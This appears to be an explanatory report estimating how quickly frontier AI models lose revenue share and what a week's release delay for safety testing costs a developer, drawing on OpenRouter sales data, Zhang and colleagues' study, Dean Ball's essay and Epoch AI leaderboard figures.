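# Revenue decay of frontier AI models and the cost of delaying a release

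## Why a week of delay can cost a developer money

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models on sale when it is released. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) puts the cost of a single frontier training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, which the developer spends before the model earns anything. The developer then has to earn that money back before rivals release comparable models, which they do within months. Developers and commentators conclude that safety work before a release is expensive, because a finished model earns nothing until it is released.

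That reasoning explains why a week of delay can cost a developer money, but to estimate how much, one has to measure how fast a model's earnings fade and how much of the developer's income depends on the new model.

### What a developer sells

The simplest product is metered use. A programmer connects software to the model through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) and pays by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. OpenAI charged $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written for Sol, its flagship GPT-5.6 model, according to the price list quoted by Willison (2026). A coding task in which Sol reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $13 at those prices.

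Individuals mostly buy subscriptions. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, an investor site's profile of Anthropic, lists plans at $20 and $100 to $200 a month. Large companies can also sign contracts that reserve computing capacity at a fixed rate. InterCapital says the API brings Anthropic more revenue than either subscriptions or reserved-capacity contracts.

A late release hurts some of these sales more than others. An API customer can often switch easily. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to nearly every developer's models, the buyer only has to change one string of text. A company that has tested and approved a model inside its own systems switches more slowly, but it may still leave. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, said in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that the risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models was "existential".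 A subscriber pays the same $20 before and after a release, so a delay reduces subscription revenue only through people who would have joined, upgraded or stayed because of the new model.

### Between the end of training and the release

When the main training run ends, the developer has a working model but still has to set up servers and check the model's safety before anyone can buy it. Staff test, for example, whether the model will help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, and how easily a user can talk it out of a refusal. If the results are bad, they train the model further or add a filter that screens requests and answers, then test again. Outside testers may repeat some of this work. When Anthropic put its Fable 5 model back on sale in July 2026, after a US export-control order had forced it offline, the model had a new safety filter that the Commerce Department's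 AI laboratory had tested, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe.

Zhang and colleagues combine evaluation, safety work and server setup into one fixed cost per release. In their model, a higher fixed cost makes a developer wait longer between releases, because each new model must improve more on the last to justify that cost. A delay costs the developer income it would otherwise have received. This lost income is harder to see than money paid out, and much easier to exaggerate or ignore.

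Some waiting periods do not delay sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days after training before they use a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Such a wait restricts use inside the company, so the developer loses sales only if it also keeps the model from customers.

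### Dean Ball's argument

In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that Willison quoted on 26 June 2026, AI policy writer Dean Ball argued that delaying a release is expensive. Developers train frontier models at enormous cost, Ball wrote, and recoup "a significant fraction" of it in the few months after the models become broadly available. After that, better models are on the market, competition grows and margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" for recouping that cost, he wrote.

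Ball was criticising the US government. That month the administration had revoked public access to Fable 5, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the government's request. He complained that nobody knew what a developer had to show to get permission for a general release. Still, he thought it probably prudent to err on the side of caution with a public release, and he wanted outside auditors to check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, which laws in California, New York and Illinois already require them to publish.

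Ball, formerly a senior policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had accepted a job at OpenAI but not started it when he published the passage. This matters because OpenAI stood to benefit from the argument. Axios reported on 18 June that he would lead a new policy team there (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). His think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, gave his start date as 6 July (Graves and Bodach, *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, 2026). In the essay, he disclosed the move, calling OpenAI his "future (but still not current) employer" and saying that nothing in the text was the company's view.

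The same reasoning applies when a developer delays a release for its own testing, because it loses sales whether or not a government caused the delay. The loss may be larger when a developer delays alone, however, because its rivals can still release models that make the waiting one obsolete. A government hold on all frontier developers would delay some of those releases too.

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated OpenAI's finances for the four months from August to December 2025 when GPT-5 was its flagship. After paying for the computing that served its users, OpenAI kept about $2 billion. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. The $2 billion is two fifths of that spending, which supports Ball's claim that developers recoup "a significant fraction" of their costs in those few months, but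 not the stronger claim that a model pays for itself in that time. Counting only four months of research probably overstates the share of its costs that GPT-5 recouped.

A week's delay costs a developer the profit it would have earned that week and cannot make up later. The shortfall does not add to this cost, because the developer has already spent the training money by the time it decides whether to test for another week, and the release date does not change how much it spent.

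Ball's argument depends on whether the developer can recover the revenue lost during a delay. If rivals' releases determine when a model stops selling well, a late start shortens its selling period. If the decline instead depends on how long the model has been on sale, a week's delay postpones the income by a week but loses little of it. Ball's "window" assumes that rivals determine the date. GPT-5 fits that assumption. Sevilla and colleagues attribute its short time in the lead to outside competition, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably ahead of the base model within three months.

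### Terms and units

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One fixed set of trained weights (the numbers that determine what a model does) sold under one name | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series has three versions: Sol, Terra and Luna |
| Revenue share | A version's revenue divided by the revenue of all paid versions in the same market and week | $2 million out of $10 million is a share of 20 percent |
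| Run-rate | Current revenue scaled up to a full year | $1.7 billion a month is a run-rate of about $20 billion |
| Log point | A unit of proportional change that adds up over time | A fall of 0.07 log points is a fall of about 6.8 percent |
| Half-life | The time in which a quantity falls to half | With a half-life of 12 weeks, a share of 20 percent is 10 percent after 12 weeks and 5 percent after 24 |
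| Gross margin | The share of revenue left after paying to run the model | $6.1 billion of revenue less $4.3 billion of computing leaves $1.8 billion, a margin of about 30 percent |

The run-rate and margin examples are Sevilla and colleagues' figures for OpenAI in late 2025. When revenue is climbing, a run-rate can overstate the year's revenue. OpenAI ended 2025 at $20 billion annualized but took in about $13.1 billion that year.

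Zhang and colleagues define the product as a single version of a model, so the product they study does not change. A model trained in 2024 answers a question today exactly as it did at launch, because its weights are fixed. If customers leave while the price stays the same, they leave because of the other models on sale.

Log points take a little more explaining. A fall of 6.8 percent a week for ten weeks does not add up to 68 percent, because each week's fall applies to what the week before left over. On a scale of natural logarithms the weekly falls do add up. If a share starts at s₀ and falls by d log points a week, then after t weeks it stands at

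s(t) = s₀ × e^(−d × t)

If the weekly decay rate d is 0.07, a model's revenue share falls by 0.7 log points in ten weeks, which leaves about half of it, since e^(−0.7) is about 0.50. The exact half-life is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the weekly rate, or 0.693 / 0.07 = 9.9 weeks. This is a realistic magnitude, since Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier version's revenue share on OpenRouter halves within about twelve weeks. Log points are close to percentage changes only when the changes are small. A fall of 3.2 log points, for example, is a fall of 96 percent.

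### Share, dollars and company revenue

Suppose a new version takes 20 percent of a market worth $10 million a week, and a year later takes 2 percent of a market worth $100 million a week. Its share has fallen by 90 percent, but it still brings in $2 million a week. Its developer has released other versions in the meantime, and the company as a whole may be earning ten times what it did. All of these figures are accurate, so someone could choose among them to argue either that models lose their value fast or that they hardly lose any.

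Something close to this happened on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues found that the median frontier version kept about four percent of its early share after a year. Over the same year the paid market on the platform grew about twelvefold, and the median frontier version still on sale at the end of it took in only 8 percent less money than it had soon after launch. (Versions that had vanished from the market by then do not count towards that figure, which flatters it somewhat.)

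Company revenue follows a different pattern because new versions keep adding to it. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. The total does depend on how the company's models compare with others. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slower growth of the third quarter, 45 percent, to a period when Anthropic's models were relatively weak. But company revenue is the wrong base for a decay rate, because customers are paying for versions already on sale, and most would keep paying while a new one waited. The cost of a week's delay is therefore not the roughly $88 million obtained by multiplying third-quarter revenue, about $1.3 billion a week, by a weekly decay of 6.8 percent.

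The mistake is easy to make because company totals are often the only figures available. Sevilla and colleagues would have preferred to study GPT-5 by itself, but they lacked revenue and cost figures for single models, so they had to treat everything OpenAI sold in those four months, including older models, as one "GPT-5 bundle".

### The inputs to an estimate

Turning Ball's argument into a sum of money takes five inputs, and it makes sense to look for them in this order:

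1. The decay rate is the proportional fall per week in a version's revenue share. It comes from the sales records of earlier versions. The price of tokens is also falling, at a rate of its own, and the two are easy to confuse.

2. Market growth converts a falling share into dollars. The choice of market matters a great deal here. OpenRouter's revenue has grown faster than that of the largest developers, and when Zhang and colleagues used the developers' growth instead, the first-year fall in a frontier version's dollar revenue came out at 67 to 78 percent rather than 8.

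3. Incremental revenue is what the new model adds after subtracting what the developer's older models would have earned from the same customers. If a model brings in $50 million a week, and $35 million of that would otherwise have gone to its predecessor, the increment is $15 million.

4. Gross margin comes in because a developer that serves fewer customers also pays for less computing. At a margin of 30 percent, $15 million of lost revenue is $4.5 million of lost profit. The loss is larger if the developer has already paid for the computers and has no other use for them.

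5. The length of the delay is the number of weeks by which the release date moves, which can be less than the time the safety work takes. If a three-week outside test starts on the same day as two weeks of server preparation that has to happen anyway, the test delays the release by one week.

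## Measuring how fast a model's revenue falls

Developers do not publish what each model version earns, so outsiders have to estimate the decay rate from a marketplace that sells many developers' models. One such marketplace, OpenRouter, publishes how many tokens each model serves. Zhang and colleagues used those figures to measure the decay and found a half-life of about twelve weeks. The most recent version of their study is dated 2 December 2026. Any estimate of what a delay costs depends heavily on that half-life and on whether customers who buy elsewhere behave like OpenRouter's.

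### From token counts to revenue shares

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a weekly sales history from 437 copies of OpenRouter's rankings pages in the Internet Archive, and took the last 22 weeks from OpenRouter's data feed. They took price and capability data from Artificial Analysis, which runs the available models through a common set of tests. The combined record covers 358 model versions from 41 developers over 138 weeks, from February 2024 to October 2026.

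The rankings give tokens, so the revenue has to come from a calculation:

weekly revenue = (price per token read × tokens read) + (price per token written × tokens written)

This works on OpenRouter because its buyers pay the developer's list price, without the volume discounts that large companies negotiate elsewhere. The revenue shares follow from these sums, leaving out free versions, which earn nothing. Zhang and colleagues checked their rebuilt token counts against separate figures that OpenRouter publishes by type of use. Across 430 models, the two sets had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale.

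A version counts as "frontier" here if its capability was in the top tenth of all versions on sale the week it arrived. Of the 176 versions with a known arrival date and at least 26 weeks of sales, 62 qualified.

A new version's share climbs for its first few weeks, while programmers connect it to their software. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that adoption settles within weeks. Zhang and colleagues therefore index each version's share to its fourth week on the platform and follow it for a year. The half-life is much shorter, at four weeks, if they start from each version's best week in its first twelve, but a best week is partly luck, so ordinary weeks look like a decline by comparison.

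### How fast the share falls

Twelve weeks after that starting point, the median frontier version had lost half of its share. It had lost three quarters after twenty weeks, and after a year it had about four percent of its original share left. Less capable versions lost share almost as quickly, and the half-life for all 176 versions together was thirteen weeks.

A regression gives a similar answer by another route. It fits one line to the log shares of all frontier versions:

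ln(share) = starting level of the version − d × age in weeks

Each version gets its own starting level, so the slope d depends only on how each version's share changes over its life, and a few very popular versions cannot distort it. The estimate of d is 0.070 log points a week for frontier versions and 0.061 for all versions. At 0.070, a share halves in ten weeks, while the median version takes twelve.

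The choice of method matters more over a full year. Zhang and colleagues estimate that revenue falls by 3.2 log points, or 96 percent, within a range of 2.4 to 3.6 log points. The low end comes from the 28 frontier versions that were still on sale a year after they arrived. It is a lower bound because developers had already withdrawn some of the versions whose revenue fell fastest. The high end comes from multiplying the weekly slope by 52.

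At the two ends of the range, one version lost 91 percent of its early share and the other lost 97 percent. The first kept three times as much of its share, 9 percent compared with less than 3. The weekly decline ranges from about 0.046 to 0.070 log points, which is a half-life of ten to fifteen weeks. An estimate of delay costs should use that whole range, with about 0.062 as its middle value.

The result does not depend much on what counts as frontier. When Zhang and colleagues narrowed the group to the top 5%, widened it to the top 20%, or changed how long a version had to be on record, the median version's half-life stayed between ten and fourteen weeks.

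### Differences between uses

OpenRouter sorts requests by what people use the model for. Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurement within each of twelve uses, this time with shares of tokens, because OpenRouter does not break revenue down by use. The table shows nine of these uses, and its last column gives predictions from the formula below.

| Use | Share of tokens | Measured decay per week | Half-life | Predicted decay per week |
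|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 0.081 | 9 weeks | 0.059 |
| Technology | 21.7% | 0.049 | 14 weeks | 0.042 |
| Science | 10.3% | 0.047 | 15 weeks | 0.039 |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 0.024 | 29 weeks | 0.038 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 0.037 | 19 weeks | 0.045 |
| Legal | 0.9% | 0.031 | 22 weeks | 0.027 |
| Translation | 0.9% | 0.000 | none | 0.032 |
| Health | 0.8% | 0.018 | 38 weeks | 0.032 |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 0.019 | 37 weeks | 0.011 |

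The spread probably exists because a better model improves some kinds of work more than others. A coding agent that misunderstands a program produces broken software, but a less capable model can still play an entertaining character. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in what customers buy. Programmers mostly use models close to the frontier, while customers use considerably less capable ones for role-play and translation.

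Zhang and colleagues put this into a formula for the yearly decay of a fixed version:

decay = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ measures how strongly customers in that use respond to capability, s is the version's share, and g is the yearly growth in the capability of the models on sale. In programming, θ is about 3.0 and g is about 1.04, with capability measured in standard deviations across models. For a version with a share of two or three percent, the rate is 3.1 log points a year, or 0.059 a week.

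Across the twelve uses, the measured decay averages 0.96 times the prediction, even though nobody fitted the formula to the decay rates. But the prediction can be far off for individual uses. For example, programming decays faster than predicted, and role-play decays more slowly.

The prediction fails completely for translation. New versions were still gaining translation customers for most of their first year, so a one-year average mixes a long rise with the fall after it. Measured from each version's peak, translation does decay, but at roughly a third of the predicted rate. Old versions also stay in use longer for translation. In 2026, 12 percent of translation tokens went to versions more than a year old, compared with 0.2 percent of programming tokens.

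So the right decay rate depends on what the delayed model is for. *State of AI* (2026), a usage study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, reports that programming and technology account for more than 80 percent of the tokens that Anthropic's Claude models serve on the platform. Programming's share for Google's models had fallen to about 18 percent by late 2025, and the rest was spread across translation, science and general questions. The platform-wide decay rate is probably too low for a new Claude model and too high for a model that people mainly use for conversation or translation.

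### Who takes the lost share

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. By February 2025 it had 83 percent of all paid revenue on OpenRouter. Late that month Anthropic released its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Within four weeks the older version had lost three quarters of its share, although its price had never changed.

This is the sharpest fall in the data, but it probably cost Anthropic much less than it seems, because customers who moved to the newer Sonnet kept paying the company. If Anthropic had held the successor back for a month, the old version would have kept some of that revenue. A developer does lose the share that goes to a rival's model. Estimating the cost of a delay therefore requires knowing who takes the share as well as how fast it falls.

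OpenAI's GPT-4o followed what Zhang and colleagues call the more common pattern. Its share of paid revenue rose to 18 percent, then fell in steps as rivals released their models. A year after launch, its share was below 1 percent.

To divide the losses between rivals and successors, Zhang and colleagues use a standard model of consumer choice called a logit. Each version has a certain appeal, and its share is its own appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on offer. In logarithms:

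change in share = change in the version's own appeal − change in total appeal

Sales records provide the left-hand side of the equation. The change in total appeal is inferred from an anchor group of versions that are at least 26 weeks old and whose price did not change that week. The appeal of these versions is assumed to stay constant, so if the group loses share, total appeal must have grown.

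For example, suppose the anchor group's share drops from 10 to 9.5 percent in a week, a fall of 0.051 log points. Total appeal has then risen by 0.051. If a frontier version's share drops from 20 to 18.5 percent in the same week, it has fallen by 0.078. Better alternatives explain 0.051 of that fall, and the remaining 0.027 is the version's own loss of appeal. The last step is to divide the 0.051 among the products that gained. If newer versions from rivals made up four fifths of the growth in total appeal, they account for four fifths of the 0.051.

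Zhang and colleagues added up these weekly pieces for the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year. Newer versions from rivals took 84 percent of the lost share and the developer's own newer versions 14 percent. Free versions and small models outside the capability tests took 6 percent. Price changes contributed almost nothing, since developers rarely change the price of a version already on sale. The versions' own appeal hardly moved, as one would expect of products that do not change. (Small items with the opposite sign bring the total back to 100.)

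#### How much the anchor matters

If the old versions in the anchor group lose appeal for reasons unrelated to rivals, the method counts that loss as growth in total appeal and attributes too much of the decline to rivals. This could easily happen, since old versions get slower, fewer companies host them, and developers announce their retirement. Excluding the versions with these problems lowers the share attributed to rivals only slightly, to 81 percent.

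The age limit matters more. With any limit between 12 and 45 weeks, rivals account for 76 to 90 percent. With a limit of 52 weeks, they account for 53 percent and the versions' own loss of appeal for 48. Zhang and colleagues prefer 26 weeks because the first year of the data has no year-old versions to serve as an anchor. That is a fair reason, but it does not show that the 52-week result is wrong.

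The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only 28 versions. Resampling them gives a 95 percent interval of 63 to 112 percent for the share of the revenue loss due to rivals. The share can exceed 100 percent because growth in a version's own appeal can offset some of the loss to rivals. Defining the frontier instead as the top tenth of versions that arrived in the same week gives a share of 68 percent.

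#### Customers who stay with one developer

A plain logit also assumes that a new model draws customers from all other models in proportion to their shares. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models instead took demand mainly from older Sonnets and had little effect on other companies' models on OpenRouter. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 succeeded without immediately taking customers from other models.

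The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Demirer and colleagues examined how demand responded to particular launches, while Zhang and colleagues added up gains over a whole year. A new Sonnet may draw Anthropic's existing customers at once, while rivals' models win customers more slowly. But the sales data behind the attribution do not show which customers moved to which models. If customers tend to stay with one developer, the 14 percent attributed to successors is too low.

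Zhang and colleagues tested this with a nested logit, a version of the model in which one developer's models can substitute more closely for each other. The successors' part rises to 36 percent (uncertainty range 15 to 62), while rivals still take 79 percent. For a developer with loyal customers, such as Anthropic, a third is a safer starting point for the successors' part than a seventh.

#### Too many releases to compare

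It is hard to test whether rivals cause the decline by comparing weeks after a rival's release with quiet weeks, because there are hardly any quiet weeks. Each of four leading versions that Zhang and colleagues examined faced between 48 and 74 rival releases of similar or better capability over its life, more than one every two weeks.

In the four weeks after such a release, an existing version's share fell by an average of 0.26 log points compared with the four weeks before. In the 310 cases with no comparable release nearby, it fell by 0.24. The similarity could mean that versions decline with age, whatever rivals do. Zhang and colleagues respond that customers take weeks to move, so those periods still contain the effects of earlier releases, and that most of the 310 cases involve models far behind the frontier.

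Two other results leave it partly open whether competition explains the whole decline. The size of a version's loss over eight weeks was unrelated to the new rival's capability or the share it won. When Zhang and colleagues added the measured gains of competing models to a regression of share on age, the effect of age fell from 0.061 to 0.035 log points a week. It should have fallen to zero if competition explained everything. They attribute the remainder to noise in the weekly figures, which is plausible because an old model's weights do not deteriorate.

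The formula that predicts decay for each use independently supports the view that rivals drive the decline, since it gets the average about right from capability growth and customers' sensitivity to it. On balance, the evidence is strong that competing models cause most of the fall, but much weaker on their exact share. A range of one half to nine tenths reflects that uncertainty better than a single estimate of four fifths.

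That supports the assumption behind Ball's "window", that rivals determine when a model stops selling well.

### When the share collapses and the dollars hold up

Market growth explains why the median surviving version on OpenRouter lost only 8 percent of its dollar revenue in a year. In log points the changes add:

change in revenue = change in share + market growth

For the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median revenue share fell by 2.45 log points between week 4 and week 52. Over the same weeks OpenRouter's paid market grew by 2.53, so the two nearly cancel. (They do not add up exactly to the measured fall of 0.09 log points, or 8 percent, because each figure is a separate median.)

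Few developers can count on their market growing twelvefold in a year, as the platform did. Zhang and colleagues estimate that total revenue grows by 1.1 log points a year at OpenAI (roughly threefold) and 1.5 at Anthropic (roughly 4.5-fold). Using Anthropic's growth instead of the platform's lowers the result by another 1.03 log points, to −1.12, a fall of 67 percent. Using OpenAI's gives −1.52, a fall of 78 percent.

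These calculations describe a hypothetical market and assume that a version would lose share as fast among a large developer's customers as it does on OpenRouter. They are also sensitive to the growth rate, which changes quickly. According to Williams's quarterly figures, Anthropic's revenue rose by 1.27 log points between the first and third quarters of 2026. That is about 2.5 log points a year, as fast as OpenRouter's growth. For a developer growing at that rate, the 8 percent figure may be more accurate than the 67 percent figure.

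However, the 8 percent depends on which versions survived. The survivors' revenue fell by 39 percent when frontier is defined as the top tenth of each week's arrivals. Versions that their developers have since retired earned their money early. The median developer announced a version's retirement eleven months after release, and by then the median version had earned 88 percent of its lifetime revenue on the platform.

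The share of a model's revenue earned in "the few months" Ball wrote about therefore depends on market growth as well as decay. If revenue falls steadily by 67 to 78 percent a year, a model earns about half of its lifetime revenue in its first six months. If revenue stays flat for a year, the early months of that year bring in no more than the later ones, even though the model is losing market share to its rivals.

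### Customers who buy elsewhere

OpenRouter is a small part of the market. The paid versions in the data took in about $2.9 billion over the 138 weeks (12,900 weekly records averaging $227,500), less than a fifth of what Anthropic alone earned in the third quarter of 2026.

Its customers are also unusual. Demirer and colleagues describe them as mostly developers of AI-based apps, disproportionately young companies and startups. Customers who choose a marketplace that makes switching easy probably want to be able to switch. The data exclude both large companies with negotiated contracts and the consumer apps that model developers run themselves, such as ChatGPT.

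Zhang and colleagues tested whether the decline came from turnover among customers, with new apps arriving on newer models while old apps shrank. They looked at 277 individual applications. Among applications that used a frontier version, that version's share of the application's tokens fell by 0.056 log points a week, and by 0.066 in the larger ones. These rates are close to the rate for the whole platform, so the same customers were moving to other models. But they were all OpenRouter customers, and their behavior may differ from that of a bank or an insurer.

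The best available evidence on large companies comes from Demirer and colleagues, who had records of individual firms' use of models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service from July 2023 to June 2025. In a given month, more than half of the firms used a single model, and most of those that used several put over 90 percent of their usage on one. The researchers interpret this as firms trying out alternatives rather than permanently dividing their work between models.

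*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper that uses OpenRouter data, found that most applications used only one model in the latest month, while 35.8 percent used two or more.

So a typical customer in either market seems to move most of its work at once when it switches models. The markets differ in how often customers switch. A startup can switch the week a better model appears, while a company that has to approve each new model first may skip several releases. Zhang and colleagues also expect enterprise customers to leave more slowly, but they have no data on how much more slowly, and the Azure results do not include a decay rate. It is therefore best to treat 0.070 log points a week as an upper limit on the decay rate of revenue from enterprise contracts.

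When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model, it usually makes that model the default in its consumer app, so traffic to the old version can fall faster there than on OpenRouter. But subscribers pay a flat fee, so a fall in one version's traffic is weak evidence of a fall in subscription income. Applying OpenRouter's decay rate to all of a developer's revenue would therefore overstate the cost of a delay, probably by a lot.

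### How many users come back

*State of AI* groups OpenRouter users by the month in which they first used a model, then counts how many still use it in later months. Most groups shrink quickly. Two of the groups with the best retention were the users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. About 40 percent of each group were still active in the fifth month.

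*State of AI* attributes this to a model being the first to do some job well enough. Customers build their software around the model and then have little reason to switch. Customers who arrive later have more alternatives and leave faster. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never had such a loyal group. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and then returned, apparently after trying something else.

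The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) compared these figures with those of other industries. He puts five-month retention at around 90 percent for business software, 80 percent for Facebook and Instagram, and between high single digits and about 40 percent for AI models.

The 40 percent user retention after five months isn't directly comparable with the median frontier version's revenue share, which had fallen to a quarter after twenty weeks. The user count gives equal weight to someone who sends one request a month and a company that spends thousands of dollars, and it leaves out new customers and market growth. A model can therefore retain many of its users while its revenue share falls sharply. If a group keeps 40 percent of its users after five months, each spending as much as before, and the market grows at OpenRouter's average pace, the group's share of the market falls to about 13 percent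 of what it was.

The retention figures suggest that many customers leave within a month or two while a smaller group stays, a difference that a single decay rate doesn't show. If the customers who stay are the ones who arrive first, a developer that releases its model a few weeks after a rival may miss out on long-term customers. *State of AI* makes roughly this argument, but it relies on a handful of charts, and no one has tested the argument on models whose release was actually delayed.

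In a simpler comparison, Demirer and colleagues found that the ten leading models on OpenRouter in late 2025 had held only 20 percent of the market four months earlier, and that none of them had existed ten months earlier. This fits a half-life of a few months, but all of these studies draw on the same marketplace, so it is not independent confirmation.

### The figure of 23 percent a year

A much lower figure also circulates. The newsletter Ninzaverse, for example, wrote that a frontier model loses about 23 percent of its economic value a year as the frontier advances. It was describing *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, the January 2026 draft of the study by Zhang and colleagues.

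The 23 percent came from a simulation. The draft assumed that a model loses 8 percent a year in any case, plus 1.5 times the growth of the frontier, which it set at 10 percent a year, for a total of 23 percent. A simulated company that stopped improving then lost share at 23 percent a year. The draft presented this match as confirmation and called the result an "empirical value", but the simulation had only reproduced its own assumptions. The result also doesn't fit the rest of the simulation, in which the company's market share fell from 25 percent to almost nothing within three years. At 23 percent a year, it would still have had more than 11 percent.

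The December version replaces the simulation, which gave a decay of 23 percent a year, with the OpenRouter measurement. Using the old figure to estimate the cost of a delay would put the weekly decay at about 0.4 percent, but the measured rate for a frontier version on OpenRouter is 6 to 7 percent. At the draft's rate, a share would take three years to halve instead of twelve weeks. Part of the gap comes from comparing a company, which can go on selling several models, with a single version. But in the December version, even a developer that stopped releasing models would lose 2.07 log points of share a year, or 87 percent.

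## Measuring how fast rivals catch up

The half-life of about twelve weeks comes from sales on a single marketplace. Test scores provide a second way to estimate the decay rate, and they are available for nearly every model, including those whose sales only the developer can see. If customers leave a version because better ones appear, how quickly those appear should predict how fast the version's revenue share falls.

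Estimates of how fast rivals catch up depend on the measure used. A model typically stays first on a leaderboard for about seven weeks. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the best closed models after four to seven months. A developer's lead over its main competitors takes nine months or more to halve. Converting any of these figures into a revenue decay rate also requires knowing how strongly customers respond to capability.

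### Time at the top of a leaderboard

In 2026, two figures circulated for how long a model stays in first place, 41 days and about seven weeks. They measure different things, and only the seven-week figure describes a typical model.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organization, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model leads the index from the time it outscores every earlier model until another model outscores it. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 to February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

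The 41-day figure comes from *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026), which presents it as how long the average frontier model stays in the lead. Its footnote cites an early 2025 post by Tunguz that lists four cases of a rival matching a leading model, after 366, 11, 141 and 41 days. The average of the four is 140 days. The 41 days is how long DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, took to match the reasoning of the leading models. It is close to Epoch's median only by coincidence.

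Epoch's figure is the better one, but it counts a change of leader whenever a model exceeds the top score, however small the margin. GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 as leader with a score less than half a point higher, although each score has an uncertainty range nine or ten points wide. Epoch says several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. Scores also change when Epoch adds new tests. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 to 161.3 between two versions of the data in mid-2026.

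Who takes over the lead matters more for the cost of a delay. The table shows the six longest leads and the successor to each, worked out from Epoch's dates.

| Model | Developer | Days in first place | Next leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
| o1 | OpenAI | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 96 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 84 | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
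| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 61 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 58 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands" 17 times, but half of these six leads ended when OpenAI released a better model of its own. OpenAI led for seven months, from April to November 2025, with four models in a row: o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. None of them led for much more than two months.

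Time in first place also doesn't measure how much better the next leader is. The Decoder notes that the jumps at the top now come faster but are smaller than in GPT-4's time. If a developer splits one large improvement into three small releases, the typical lead gets shorter even though the frontier moves no faster. Developers do release this way. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, said in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* that they put out variants "every one or two weeks".

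### The lag of open-weight models

Longpre also put the gap between the best closed models and open-weight ones at three to six months, citing Epoch's research. In October 2025, Epoch estimated an average gap of three months since January 2023. Its latest overall estimate, from 29 May 2026, is an average of four months over the first five months of 2026.

The four-month lag depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores each time. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, so a model that is probably still worse can qualify. If Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be higher outright, the lag would be six months.

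The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Open-weight models were on average 8 points behind in early 2026, with an uncertainty range of 7 to 11. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

The choice of index can matter as much as the definition. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on Artificial Analysis's index. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 scored slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was seven months old.

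Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models do worse on tests with private questions and closed developers do not always release their best models. Later estimates of the lag for single skills are mostly longer. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of furniture assembly. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from a previous range of six to ten months. Four to seven months is therefore a fair range for early and mid-2026.

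Zhang and colleagues get a similar result using their own capability scale. The best open-weight model was 0.76 standard deviations behind the frontier in early 2024 and 0.39 behind in spring 2026. The frontier advances by 1.03 standard deviations a year, so the 2026 gap is equivalent to about four and a half months of progress.

This lag measures how soon customers can get the same capability from a model that any company may host, usually at a much lower price. It leaves out closed rivals, which can win those customers much sooner. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if every closed developer stopped improving its models and only the open-weight alternative kept up with the frontier, each of them would still lose 0.53 log points of share a year, or 41 percent. In log points, that is about a quarter of what a developer would lose if it alone stopped releasing models while its rivals continued.

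### How long a developer's lead lasts

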